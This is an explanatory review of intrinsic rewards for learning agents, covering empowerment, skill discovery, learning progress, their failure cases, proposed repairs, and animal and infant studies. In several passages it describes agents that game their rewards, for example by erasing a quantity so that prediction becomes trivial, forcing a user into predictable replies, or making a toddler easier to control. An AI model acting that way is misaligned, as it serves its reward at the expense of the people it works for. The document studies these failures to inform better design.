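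Ji and colleagues also relate empowerment to how quickly an agent can reach other states. Suppose the agent repeatedly starts in the same place and tries to reach state one. If it picks A or B at random each time, it succeeds 45% of the time and needs 2.22 attempts on average. If it always picks A, it needs 1.25 on average, a reduction by a factor of 1.78, or 0.83 bits. The average saving in bits over all skills and the states they lead to is exactly the effective empowerment, 0.447 bits here. Potential empowerment is the largest average saving that any set of skills can achieve.

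This explains why doorways often have high empowerment. An agent in a doorway that commits to going left or right will reach that room much sooner than one that keeps switching between them. When Ji and colleagues divided a grid with a wall that had an opening, empowerment over a long horizon was highest around the opening. Over a short horizon, the middle of each half also scored highly. A doorway may therefore be a good place for a household robot to wait.

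### Does more control mean more reward?

The most direct result about later tasks in *The Geometry of Empowerment* is a lower bound on how well an agent will do after it learns the reward. The agent can't learn anything new at that point and simply uses its best existing skill. If $J$ is the average reward it then gets, averaged over random tasks,

$$J \;\ge\; 0.34\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{eff}}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective empowerment of its skills in bits, and 0.34 is a rounded constant. Salge and colleagues had conjectured that empowerment leads to behaviour that helps with a range of goals, and Ji and colleagues describe their theorem as a partial answer.

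The theorem requires a finite number of states. Its simplest form assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states, so no state is more likely than any other to be worth reaching.

In our example, the theorem guarantees that an agent that knows A and B will earn an average reward of at least 0.15. The agent actually earns 0.68, so the guarantee is correct but loose. Ji and colleagues found that it gets looser as the number of skills grows, which makes it less useful for a robot that needs many skills.

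If the agent also knew C, its average reward would be 0.69, an improvement of about 1.5%. C is the best policy for only about 8% of random rewards, and its advantage is usually small. So a missing skill can have little effect on the average over all possible tasks but still halve the return for an owner who only wants tea.

A state with more empowerment can also lead to less reward. In an example from Ji and colleagues, one state has two actions that always reach two different destinations. Another has three actions, each aimed at a different destination and reaching it 77% of the time. The first state has 1 bit of potential empowerment and the second has 0.57, but an agent that starts from the second state does better after learning the reward, averaging 0.95 against 0.80. Part of this difference comes from the theorem's scaling, which makes rewards more variable when there are more destinations.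 If rewards were equally variable in both cases, the first state would be slightly better, but the second would be better if its actions worked 80% of the time.

The bound fails completely in continuous spaces. A robot with perfect sensors and infinitely many positions for a cup could have unlimited empowerment, even if all the positions were within a millimetre of each other. But if the owner's satisfaction changes only gradually with the cup's position, all of these positions are almost equally good.

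The theorem also gives no guarantee if rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills can't affect. If owners differ only in how much they like a door to be shut, each owner will value forty distinguishable ways of shutting it equally. Ji and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of skills, so a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still give the agent no advantage in adapting to its task.

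### What reaching many goals requires

All these results start from control and show what it is useful for. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, instead start from a list of goals. They want to measure how much power a person has when a robot assists them, but the same mathematics works for a robot that pursues goals by itself.

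Suppose there are $N$ goals and the agent gets one of them at random. If it reaches its goal with an average probability of $P$, then

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}$$

where, when $P$ is better than random guessing,

$$B = \log_2 N - h(P) - (1-P)\log_2(N-1)$$

Here $h(P)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $P$, and $B$ is zero if $P$ is no better than guessing. $I(G;\xi)$, the *goal revelation*, is how much an observer could learn about the goal $G$ by watching the sequence of states $\xi$. $I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi)$ is the information the agent's actions carry into those states, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the most they could carry.

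The first step works because, if the agent usually achieves its goal, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result. The theorem assumes that all goals are equally likely, that no single sequence of states can satisfy two of them, and that none is already satisfied at the start. The agent must also observe the full state and keep the same goal for a fixed number of steps. If another agent is present, such as an assistant, its actions can depend only on the state.

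With four goals and a 90% chance of reaching each, $B$ is 1.37 bits. An agent in a state with less empowerment than this can't have a 90% chance of reaching each of the four. This is good evidence that a general agent needs control. But an agent with a lot of control may still be unable to reach the goals people care about.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example where maximising empowerment leads to the wrong choice. A person has four goals, three steps and an assistant that can either unlock the routes to the goals or switch on a board with seven toggles. With the board on, the person can flip one toggle or do nothing at each step, so empowerment is $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits. With the routes unlocked, the person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps or never reach one, so empowerment is $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment switches on the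 board, which leaves every goal unreachable. Adding more toggles or steps makes the difference in empowerment as large as we like.

Goal revelation would avoid the board, but it can be high even when people don't get what they want. If the controls for a kettle and an oven are crossed, an observer can still work out which one a person wanted, even though the person always gets the other. This is a serious problem for an assistant that serves somebody else's goals. It matters less for a robot that discovers its own skills, because the robot can call the skill that turns on the kettle "kettle".

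To find out how often these measures disagree in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every state offered eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. In about 79% of pairs of states from the same environment, the state with more empowerment also had the higher $B$, and so the better chance of reaching a random goal. The state with the most empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 58% of environments. They compare this with a coin flip, but picking one of 50 states at random would give only 2%. Empowerment is therefore a decent guide in these environments, but they are favourable ones because every outcome is a goal, so an agent can't gain control over things that don't matter.

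### The tasks people actually set

A real kitchen has many such things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that human goals are few and coarse compared with the world, because we care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. Suppose a kitchen has 100 objects, which can each be in any of ten places. A robot that could put every object in any of its ten places would have 332 bits of empowerment. If its owner might make any of 1,000 requests, distinguishing those requests takes only 10 bits. The robot could increase its empowerment for a long time without learning anything its owner will ask for.

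Guarantees that cover every possible reward give equal importance to all those arrangements. Almost none would be a sensible request, so we can't infer much about how well the robot will make tea from a guarantee about the average. A worst-case guarantee does cover making tea, but it may lead the robot to prepare mainly for rewards nobody would choose.

Control rewards could also work better on real tasks than these theorems suggest, because many real tasks need the same few abilities, such as gripping a handle or opening a door. A robot that learns these abilities early is prepared for far more tasks than it would be if the tasks were random rewards. The proofs leave this out because they treat states as unrelated and don't count how much one skill helps the robot learn another.

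A designer who knows something about the later tasks can use that knowledge to choose what the robot should control. The Crafter agents in the previous section benefited from such knowledge, since they were rewarded only for controlling the inventory. A kitchen robot rewarded only for controlling the dishes and the food would have far fewer bits of control to gain, but its owner would be more likely to want the control it gained.

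## Where the rewards go wrong: false alarms and misses

Suppose an agent that needs food can reach a dial and a lever. The dial has 64 settings but isn't connected to anything. The lever opens or closes a food store. The agent can produce 64 different readings with the dial, so the dial offers $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits of control, while the lever offers only $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A control reward therefore favours the dial, although turning it never helps with anything.

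Looking further ahead can correct this. Suppose that the agent starves after 100 steps unless it opens the store, and that a dead agent senses nothing. The table shows how much control the agent has in each of three places if it must stay there.

| Devices in reach | Control 10 steps ahead | Control 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dial only | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Dial and lever | 7 bits | 6.02 bits |

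With a horizon of 10 steps, the agent prefers the dial to the lever and starves. The dial alone gives it no control over a horizon of 200 steps, because the agent will be dead whatever it does. With both devices, it can end up dead, or alive with the dial at any of 64 settings, which makes 65 outcomes. The longer horizon gives the agent a reason to eat, but most of its control still comes from the dial.

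A household robot wouldn't get even this much correction, because it survives whether or not its owner gets tea. A reward for learning progress would at least stop once the robot had learned to set the dial.

### Skills that differ only in posture

A robot can maximize a skill-discovery reward just by holding different postures. Suppose there are eight skill labels, and the robot learns to hold three of its joints bent or straight in a different combination for each one. A classifier can tell these $2^3 = 8$ postures apart perfectly, so the reward reaches its maximum of 3 bits and the robot can't increase it by taking a step.

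Something like this does happen. *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (Laskin, 2022) shows that after 2 million steps of practice on several simulated bodies, the method of *Diversity is All You Need* had learned a small set of static skills, so the bodies mostly held poses.

The same method had looked much better on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, when episodes ended as soon as the robot lost its balance. Agents trained with it scored well on hopping without being rewarded for it. But so did an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step, which it could keep collecting only by staying upright. When episodes had a fixed length whether or not the robot fell, both kinds of agent scored far lower on hopping. The useful behaviour seems to have come largely from a designer's rule for ending the episode.

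Laskin blames the classifiers. A body that can do many things needs a classifier that can handle many skills, and older classifiers would need an enormous amount of varied experience to do so accurately. On this view, the mutual information objective is sound, but researchers need to approximate it better.

That can't be the whole explanation, since the 6 bits for the dial are exact. A more powerful classifier can also make things worse, as Ji and colleagues found when theirs picked up tiny differences in movement. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) gives two reasons. In a space with many features, a few skills can easily occupy separate regions without behaving noticeably differently. A neural network can also overfit to the random movements that untrained skills make, so it rewards accidental differences before the robot has learned anything. Designers can limit how sharply the classifier's output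 changes between similar inputs, but too strict a limit could hide real differences.

Lintunen also measures how many different skills an agent has. The measure, the Vendi Score, is calculated from the similarities between skills and ranges from 1, if all the skills are the same, to $n$, if all $n$ are completely different. Two skills with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 skills. In one example, eight random skills counted as 2.6 and eight skills trained with mutual information counted as 7.6. Training clearly made the skills more different, but Lintunen didn't test whether it made them useful, and eight different postures could score just as high.

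### Full control and no knowledge

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that control, knowledge and accurate prediction can come apart completely. The paper is a working draft, but its three main counterexamples are simple enough to check by hand:

1. An agent sees a hidden number directly, and its actions have no effect on anything. It has perfect knowledge and zero empowerment.
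2. An agent never sees the hidden number but can set an unrelated display to any of $2^m$ values. It has $m$ bits of empowerment and no knowledge of the number.
3. An agent has to predict a quantity that depends on the hidden number. It sets the quantity to zero and predicts zero. Its prediction is perfect, and it still knows nothing about the number.

The second agent has found the dial. The third shows a risk of mastery rewards, because an agent can reduce its errors by making the world simpler instead of understanding it. A robot that can't tell whether the milk is fresh could pour it down the sink and then predict that the bottle will be empty. Csaky gives the example of a language agent that forces its user into a narrow set of replies. The replies become predictable, but the agent hasn't learned what the user wants.

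Csaky also calculated how much this hurts performance on a later task. The agent must use a hidden number with 16 possible values (4 bits). An agent that hasn't learned the number can only guess, and succeeds one time in 16.

| Situation | What the agent maximises | Later success | Bits still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated display has 256 settings | Empowerment | 6.2% | 4 |
| A sensor works only after a preparatory action | Information gained in the next step | 6.2% | 4 |
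| The agent can inspect a quantity or erase it | Accuracy of its final prediction | 6.2% | 4 |
| The training task uses only part of the number | Training return | 25% | 2 |

These agents maximise their rewards exactly, so better learning wouldn't help them. The third result, however, depends on how the agent breaks a tie, because inspecting and erasing both allow a perfect prediction. Csaky built all four situations to produce failures. The results don't measure how often such situations arise, but they show that no amount of control guarantees any useful knowledge.

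### The noisy television

The best-known trap for agents with intrinsic rewards is a television that shows random pictures. Suppose an agent exploring a building passes a screen that shows one of 16 equally likely pictures at each step. Like the faulty light switch, the screen produces a surprise reward indefinitely, here 4 bits per step, so the agent may never leave.

In theory, mastery and control rewards both escape, as they do at the switch. Learning progress is again zero on average. For control, let $A$ be the agent's action, $X$ the part of the result that depends on it, and $N$ the picture, which is random and independent of both. Then

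$$I(A;X,N) = I(A;X) + I(A;N \mid X) = I(A;X)$$

because the picture carries no information about what the agent did. The television adds nothing to the control reward, however many pictures it has.

Most of the experimental evidence is about simpler kinds of noise. For mastery, the systems of Schmidhuber and of Oudeyer and colleagues avoided noise, but the fixed-step predictors of Linke and colleagues didn't, so avoiding noise depends on the learner as well as the reward. For control, *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) reports that representations learned from control led to much higher rewards on later tasks with severe noise, including tasks where the agent sees only camera images. None of these experiments let an agent choose between watching a television and leaving it.

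Noise can also inflate a real control reward when data are scarce. If no picture appears twice, a flexible classifier can memorise which skill the agent was using when it saw each one. The classifier will then identify the skills perfectly on its training data, and the agent will be rewarded for control it doesn't have.

Both rewards can also attract an agent to certain kinds of television. If the agent gets a remote control and each of 16 channels shows a recognisable programme, choosing a channel gives it 4 bits of control. If every channel shows random pictures, the remote gives it no control, because it can't choose what it sees. A learning-progress reward would no longer favour the 16 channels once the agent knew them, but it might keep the agent watching a quiz show that introduced a new learnable game every day.

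### Things worth knowing that nobody can control

The property that protects control rewards from noise also makes them miss things. Bastankhah and colleagues treat the classifier in skill discovery as two summaries, one of the state where a skill starts and one of the state it leads to. They prove that if the classifier is ideal and keeps only what helps identify the skill, the summaries leave out features that are irrelevant to control.

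A designer often wants two situations to get the same starting summary when the agent can do the same things in both. Two maze positions that differ only in wall colour get the same summary, and so do two versions of a game with the jump and crouch buttons swapped. A locked door and an open door get different summaries because the open door gives the agent more to do.

Suppose a robot's owner dries washing outside and wants it indoors only on wet days. It rains on 30% of days, and a barometer in the hall always shows when rain is coming. A robot that ignores the barometer does best by always leaving the washing out, which is right 70% of the time. A robot that reads it can be right every time, so reading the barometer adds 0.3 to its success rate. But the robot can't affect the barometer or the weather, and rain doesn't change its ability to carry a basket. A representation trained for control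 can therefore omit the barometer.

A reward for progress in prediction could pick out the barometer, because the robot's errors in predicting the weather would fall as it learned what the needle meant. For the same reason, the reward could also lead the robot to learn to predict the traffic lights outside. Using both rewards should reduce misses but increase false alarms.

The same applies to people and animals. A robot carrying hot soup needs to predict where a toddler will run, whether or not it can influence the toddler. A control reward gives the robot a reason to study only the parts of the toddler's behaviour that affect what the robot can do, and it may also give the robot a reason to make the toddler easier to control.

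### Narrow passages, late rewards and rare events

Some useful activities require the robot to give up control for a while. Suppose a robot has 6 bits of control at the worktop. A narrow passage leads to a workshop where it would have 8 bits, but the passage takes 10 steps, and in it the robot has only 1 bit. If the robot maximises the discounted sum of its empowerment, then

$$\text{staying} = \frac{6}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{going} = \frac{1 + 7\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

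The robot will cross the passage if it looks far enough ahead. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying is worth 120 and crossing about 104, so it stays. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying is worth 600 and crossing about 733, so it crosses.

Carrying a full tray is harder to justify under this reward. It occupies the robot's grippers for 10 steps, and afterwards the robot is back at the worktop with the same 6 bits as before, so the trip is a loss for every $\gamma$ below 1. Skill discovery may still teach the robot to carry trays if it counts the tray's position as an outcome, but it can also miss skills whose results lie between those of other skills, like the uncovered policy for making tea.

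Late benefits cause a similar problem. In Csaky's second test, the agent has to take a preparatory action before a sensor will work, much as a robot must switch on the light before it can read a label. The preparatory action reveals nothing by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead values all first actions equally and has no reason to choose it. Csaky acknowledges that an agent planning over the whole period could match his method in some of these cases.

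Planning further ahead doesn't solve the problem of rare events. Suppose the robot needs a fire extinguisher in one task in 1,000, and a fire is as bad for its owner as 1,000 failed requests. If practice always prevented the loss, it would be worth $0.001 \times 1000 = 1$ failed request per task, far more than the 0.06 for practising rice in the earlier example. But with a learning-progress reward that uses 100 attempts per window, it takes 200 fires to measure progress even once. If fires happen once in 10,000 episodes, that takes 2 million episodes. Someone would have to set up fire drills, and they would do so because they already knew that fires matter.

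### Leaving things alone

A good household robot also has to know when to do nothing. It shouldn't open the oven while a soufflé is rising or tidy away papers its owner has spread across the table.

This kind of restraint lowers a control reward. In the earlier example of a kitchen with 100 objects and ten places for each, the robot had 332 bits of control. If it learned never to move 40 of the objects, it would lose $40\log_2 10 = 133$ of those bits. Its owner might gladly accept that loss, but the reward measures only how many outcomes the robot can choose from.

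A mastery reward fails to pick out restraint for a different reason. On its first day, the robot always leaves the soufflé alone because it can't open the oven. Its success rate is already 100%, so there is no progress to reward. The rate falls once the robot practises opening doors. An agent that uses absolute learning progress could detect the fall and practise leaving the oven shut, but only if a designer had included that in its list of skills. Otherwise, the robot may get worse at leaving things closed as it gets better at opening them.

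### Choosing what counts

The simplest repair is to count control only over variables a designer picks. In Crafter, for example, Ji and colleagues counted only the inventory, which is 12 of the 1,345 numbers the agent observed. A similar choice would exclude the dial, but it assumes the designer knows which variables will be useful to control.

Lintunen points out that designers of skill-discovery methods often use what they know about later tasks to choose the number of skills, the features the classifier sees, and what it means for two skills to differ. VendiRL makes the last choice explicit by letting the designer supply any measure of similarity. In a two-dimensional world, one measure led agents to spread out in different directions, and another led them to cover areas of different sizes. A designer who expects delivery tasks could choose the first. But if the later tasks are unknown,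 there is no obvious way to choose.

Csaky proposes a repair, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, that needs less hand-picking. It checks what would happen if the agent set a variable to different values. If this would neither help the agent learn the hidden quantity it needs nor change its later task reward, the method penalises control over that variable. It also rewards preparatory actions that make useful observations possible. With this method, success rose to 100% in all four of the tests above.

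However, someone must specify which hidden quantity matters and, if there is a task, what its reward is. For the dial and the lever, they would have to specify that food matters. Csaky calls this choice a normative problem of task design, and his exact tests also gave the method a correct model of the world. The results are good evidence that a control reward can ignore distractions once someone has specified what matters, but they are much less useful for a robot that has not yet received a request.

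### Rewarding large changes

Another repair is to reward skills for ending far apart instead of merely being distinguishable. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2024) do this in *METRA*. Their method learns to map each state $s$ to a point $\phi(s)$, and keeps states that are one step apart within a distance of 1. Each skill is a direction $z$ in this space, and its reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s)) \cdot z, \qquad \|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \le 1$$

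Over an episode, the rewards add up to the net distance the agent moves in the skill's direction. The total is at most 3 for a posture that takes 3 steps to reach, but can be up to 200 for a walk across the building that takes 200 steps. Small wobbles of a joint no longer add much to the total, because they cancel out.

Ji and colleagues' standard classifier has a similar restriction. When they replaced it with the more flexible one, the ball visited much less of the arena. This supports the idea that distance discourages trivial differences, at least for moving around.

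The assumption is that changes which take many steps matter more than changes which take few. This is often true of travel, but switches are often an exception. If the useless dial turns one click per step, its ends are 63 steps apart, so turning it all the way can earn 63. Opening the food store takes one step and can earn at most 1, unless the agent can use the food to reach other distant states. Shutting off a leaking gas tap also takes very few steps, even though it is important.

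### Asking a model what is interesting

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find useful, so a robot could use one to identify a fire extinguisher as more important than a dial. *OMNI* (Zhang et al., 2024) used a language model to suggest tasks that were both learnable and interesting, and used learning progress to choose which of them the agent should practise. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar et al., 2025) used a vision-language model to compare images by how interesting they were, and trained a reward on these comparisons.

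*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), a newer system, combines a language model's judgement with a test of mastery. The model reads a game's source code and proposes skills as short programs. Each program checks whether the agent has succeeded and lists the skills it needs first. For example, a program for crafting a stone pickaxe sends the agent to mine stone if it has none. In a separate step, the model selects up to two proposals that look correct, feasible and new. The system then trains a copy of the agent on them and keeps a skill only if its success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points.

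The researchers tested three systems that use language models to choose goals. The table shows the median success rate across sets of achievements that people defined, with the average in brackets.

| Environment | CODE-SHARP | OMNI | ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic: 22 achievements | 94.8% (67.2%) | 15.8% (39.2%) | 8.1% (39.8%) |
| XLand-MiniGrid: 20 tasks with objects and doors | 79.2% (61.6%) | 2.2% (19.3%) | 29.7% (45.4%) |
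| AI2-THOR: 98 tasks in a realistic kitchen | 66.7% (56.1%) | 0% (20.1%) | 0% (22.0%) |

The kitchen results are the most relevant to a household robot, and they are encouraging for short tasks. CODE-SHARP's agent succeeded 34.2% of the time on three-step tasks, but only 6.9% on tasks with four or more steps. It cooked a sliced potato, a six-step task, in 16.7% of episodes.

Much of CODE-SHARP's lead comes from the way it builds new skills from old ones. When Bornemann and colleagues kept its skills but replaced the links between them with fixed lists of steps, the median in Craftax-Classic fell to 38.9%. Better judgement about what is interesting therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference between these systems. The comparison also doesn't include an agent rewarded only for control, so it can't show how much a model's judgement adds to such a reward.

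In a longer run, the system found about 90 skills in an extended version of the game. A language model then wrote programs that combined them to do four difficult sets of tasks, without further training. The agent scored 50.5, compared with 47.9 for one that had trained on the game's own rewards and then practised each set. It did better at crafting and at fighting through a dungeon, but worse at navigation and in the mines. That is impressive for skills learned without those tasks, though the experimenters kept all the agents' health above a minimum so that they wouldn't die early.

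These methods rely on later tasks resembling what people have written about. Bornemann and colleagues removed references to the achievements from the game's code, but a model could easily infer that a game with iron and pickaxes involves mining iron. They also found that performance depended heavily on the model's prior knowledge when less of the environment was visible. If a robot worked with unfamiliar machines, the model might have no basis for judging which controls mattered.

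A language model may also be unable to judge what is interesting without knowing the task. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) tested Motif, which trains a reward on a language model's preferences between situations. Without an explicit description of the task, the model's preferences were correct 50.2% of the time, about the same as chance.

### Control over one's own concepts

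The dial looks valuable partly because of how the agent describes the world. If the agent recorded only whether the dial had moved, the dial would offer 1 bit instead of 6. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, argue that ordinary empowerment is vulnerable to this dependence on description because someone outside the agent may have defined the states. They propose *representational empowerment*, which measures the agent's control over its own knowledge.

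One of their examples is an agent in a game like Minecraft. Ordinary empowerment might lead it to build a wooden fortress suited to a particular forest, which would be useless if the agent moved to a desert. Representational empowerment would instead reward it for knowledge of materials and building methods that it could recombine anywhere. In the version of Dai and colleagues, this is

$$\mathcal{R}_T(z) = \max_{p(U)} I(U;\,Z_T \mid Z_0 = z)$$

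where $z$ is the agent's current set of concepts and models, $U$ is a sequence of $T$ edits to it, such as adding or removing a concept, and $Z_T$ is the result. The formula is the same as for ordinary empowerment, except that edits replace actions and concepts replace sensor readings.

Concepts can therefore cause the same problem as the dial. An agent that could give one idea any of 64 names would have 6 bits of control over its own vocabulary. Dai and colleagues deal with this by counting two sets of concepts as different only if they let the agent achieve different goals. Zhou and colleagues likewise consider a new piece of knowledge for long-term storage only after it has helped with a task.

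#### Choosing how closely to look

Dai and colleagues tested the idea in a world of flasks whose temperature, colour and weight affect one another. The agent chooses which property to change and whether to measure the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Fine measurements distinguish more values but are noisier. The table shows how well simulated agents worked out the causal links in new tasks that shared some structure with earlier ones. The $F_1$ score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

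| How the agent chose | $F_1$ on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Representational empowerment for detail, ordinary empowerment for changes | 0.703 |
| Representational empowerment for both | 0.592 |
| Information gain for both | 0.383 |
| At random | 0.365 |
| Ordinary empowerment for both | 0.120 |

Ordinary empowerment did much worse than random choice. It always scored fine measurements higher, even when noise made them less useful, because eight possible readings look like more control than two. But once the agents had used representational empowerment to choose the level of detail, ordinary empowerment was a good guide to which property to change. When the agents chose the level of detail at random instead, the score of the best combination fell from 0.703 to 0.376.

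Representational empowerment also adapted the level of detail to the reliability and number of measurements. It selected medium detail 63% of the time when medium measurements were the most reliable, and fine detail 97% of the time when fine measurements were. When coarse measurements were the most reliable, it still selected fine detail 91% of the time, because 1,000 measurements were enough to average out the noise. With 20 measurements, it selected coarse detail 59% of the time. In an experiment with 70 people, the same measure predicted their choices of detail better than the alternatives did. The participants chose medium detail most often.

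#### Keeping concepts that help later

Dai and colleagues then let a language model invent concepts for agents in two kinds of grid world. The program estimates the value of a new concept $\sigma$ by

$$\hat V(\sigma) = q(\sigma)\sum_{g \in W(\sigma)}\left[\,\hat p(g \mid \text{with } \sigma) - \hat p(g \mid \text{without } \sigma)\,\right] - \lambda c_\sigma$$

Here $q(\sigma)$ is an estimate of whether the concept is valid, and $W(\sigma)$ is a set of practice goals that the agent can't yet reach but might reach with the concept. The term in brackets is the improvement in the agent's success at each goal, and $\lambda c_\sigma$ is the penalty for keeping the concept. This formula favours a general rule for fetching a key over a rule for picking up an object at one particular position.

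In new environments, agents that selected concepts this way succeeded 47% of the time in one kind of world and 48% in the other, while agents that kept every reliable concept succeeded 3% and 6% of the time. Both groups used the same source of proposals, so the difference in success came from the selection. The effects are large, but they come from three runs in each of two simple kinds of world.

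Every method failed in one new environment, which required the agent to put one object next to another and then do the same with a second pair. All the practice goals that the language model had proposed involved single objects or the agent's own state. Even when the model suggested the concept "next to", the concept was not useful for any of these goals. The sum in the formula was zero and the penalty was still positive, so the program discarded the concept the agent would need.

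### Who decides what is useful?

All these repairs bring in a judgement about usefulness from outside the intrinsic reward. A designer picks the inventory, a distance measure gives more weight to long journeys, a language model reproduces what people have found interesting, and practice goals determine which concepts are worth keeping. A critic could fairly object that the intrinsic reward was supposed to supply this judgement itself. It has achieved little if a designer has to specify that food matters and dials don't.

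One reply is that animals and people don't start from nothing either. Evolution gave them hunger, pain and senses that register some things and ignore others. Children also get help from their culture, including spoons, toys and parents who tell them to leave the oven alone. It would be odd to require a robot to learn without similar help.

This is a good reply to the demand that a reward should need no outside help. A formula that ignores the tasks can't be right to prefer a food lever to a dial in every possible world, because in some worlds the dial is what matters. The help can also be small. Picking 12 numbers out of 1,345 takes about 96 bits if every choice is equally plausible, as much as 12 characters of ordinary computer text.

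But the reply doesn't show that a particular designer chose well. Evolved choices were selected by survival over many generations, while Ji and colleagues tested theirs against a list of achievements, many of which were about filling the inventory. Even evolved choices can fail when conditions change, and a household robot may face requests that its designer didn't foresee when choosing its variables.

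Researchers can test whether the intrinsic reward contributes anything by keeping the outside judgement fixed and changing only the reward. In the flask experiment, agents had the same three levels of detail available, and those using representational empowerment chose among them far better than those using information gain or choosing at random. In the grid worlds, the selection rule helped a great deal when the source of concepts stayed the same. So an intrinsic reward can help an agent choose well once somebody has provided suitable options and goals. The experiments give much less reason to think that the agent could have found them using the reward alone.

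## Whether animals and people find mastery and control rewarding in themselves

Evolution may have given animals rewards for mastery and control, just as it gave them hunger and pain. Barto, Singh and Chentanez speculate in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* that evolution tuned these rewards to pick out widely useful skills without missing too many of them. They equate the result with the "drive for mastery" that psychologists have discussed for over half a century.

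Animals could have a drive for mastery and control even if it were poor at picking out useful skills, so we first ask whether they have one. This is hard to establish because an animal that works at a puzzle may enjoy getting better at it, but it may also like the feel of the moving parts, want relief from a dull cage, or expect its efforts to lead to something good.

### Monkeys and mechanical puzzles

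Harlow gave rhesus monkeys puzzles with parts such as pins, hooks and hasps, and the monkeys got better at taking them apart even without food. Di Domenico and Ryan (2017), in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, report that after he added rewards, the rewarded monkeys played with the puzzles less of their own accord than monkeys that were never rewarded.

If the monkeys had been working in the vague hope of food, real food should have made them keener. But adding it may also have turned the puzzle into a way to get food. A monkey that has found food behind a hasp has a reason to look there again and to give up when there is none, even if it used to enjoy working the hasp. These early experiments were also small. One, by Harlow and colleagues, compared two groups of four monkeys.

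Later experiments found a similar effect in people, who lost interest in activities they had enjoyed once they were given tangible rewards for them. Positive feedback and a choice between activities usually increased interest, as we would expect if people like to feel competent and in control. But praise is pleasant for other reasons too, so the feedback results don't settle whether people find competence rewarding in itself.

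Butler and Harlow put monkeys one at a time into a dimly lit box with a blue door and a yellow door. The blue door was always unlocked, and a monkey that pushed it open could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to choose the blue door, and most kept pushing it for many hours. Harlow took this as evidence of a drive to explore.

Brown doubted this in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961) and suggested other reasons why a monkey shut in a box might open the door. The monkey may be anxious, and seeing other monkeys may calm it. It can also hear the colony outside and may want to see what is making the noise. Or it may be short of stimulation, since monkeys opened the door more often the longer they had gone without seeing anything. Brown also pointed out that the sight of the laboratory can't prompt a monkey to open the door, because the monkey doesn't see the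 laboratory until the door is open.

Opening a door takes little skill, so the box experiments are better evidence about curiosity than about mastery. Harlow's puzzle experiments are more relevant to mastery. Rats quickly lose interest in a new object, but Harlow's monkeys kept dismantling puzzles they already knew, so novelty is a poor explanation unless monkeys are much slower to get bored. The monkeys may also have found the feel and movement of the parts rewarding, which is harder to rule out because they experienced these every time they succeeded.

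### White's drive for competence

Some psychologists tried to fit the monkeys' behavior into Clark Hull's theory of bodily drives, such as hunger, by adding drives to explore and to manipulate things. White (1959) argued in *Motivation reconsidered* that this didn't work.

An act like eating satisfies a drive like hunger for a while, but exploration has no such act. Animals also often behave in ways that make them more excited or curious, but hungry animals don't try to get hungrier. White reviewed evidence that exploration and manipulation can be rewarding even when they have never led to food. This counts against an explanation that a defender of Hull could give, that animals explore because exploring once led to food.

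White therefore proposed a general motive, *effectance*, which animals satisfy by having effects on their surroundings. He described it as "what the neuromuscular system wants to do when it is otherwise unoccupied". The motive takes over when hunger and fear are not pressing, and the satisfaction comes from the activity itself. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace a similar idea to Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 about the pleasure of being a cause.

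Another theory was that animals explore to relieve the anxiety that unfamiliar objects cause. Di Domenico and Ryan accept that some cautious investigation works like this. But people and animals also seek out new problems when they don't have to, and in those cases interest seems to be stronger than anxiety.

Brown's other complaint, that such explanations are circular, applies to White as well as to the theories White rejected. Psychologists inferred an exploratory drive from the fact that an animal explored, then used the drive to explain why it explored. Saying that a monkey solves puzzles because it has a drive for competence is just as circular. To test for such a drive, an experimenter has to change how much control an animal has and keep everything else the same, for example by showing two animals the same moving object and letting only one of them move it.

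### Babies and mobiles

Watson and Ramey tested how babies respond to controlling a mobile in *Reactions to Response-Contingent Stimulation in Early Infancy* (1972). Eight-week-old babies lay under a mobile for ten minutes a day over two weeks, each with its head on a pressure-sensitive pillow. Pressing the pillow made the mobile turn for some babies, while for others it turned by itself. Only the babies who controlled the mobile came to press the pillow more often. Rovee-Collier later tied a ribbon from a mobile to each baby's foot, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to move the mobile.

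The increase in activity doesn't show that babies like control, though these results are often presented as evidence that they do. Babies who simply liked to see a mobile move would also learn to kick only if kicking moved it, just as a rat learns to press a lever only if the lever delivers food. The comparison with a mobile that moves by itself rules out that the movement merely excites babies into kicking, but it doesn't show whether their reward is the movement or the control.

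Other observations are more helpful. Yiu and colleagues describe studies in which babies kept kicking or turning their heads after they stopped watching the result, except for a brief glance to check that it still worked. Babies also smiled and cooed when their actions reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. In a 2023 study by Sloan and colleagues, babies alternated between kicking and lying still.

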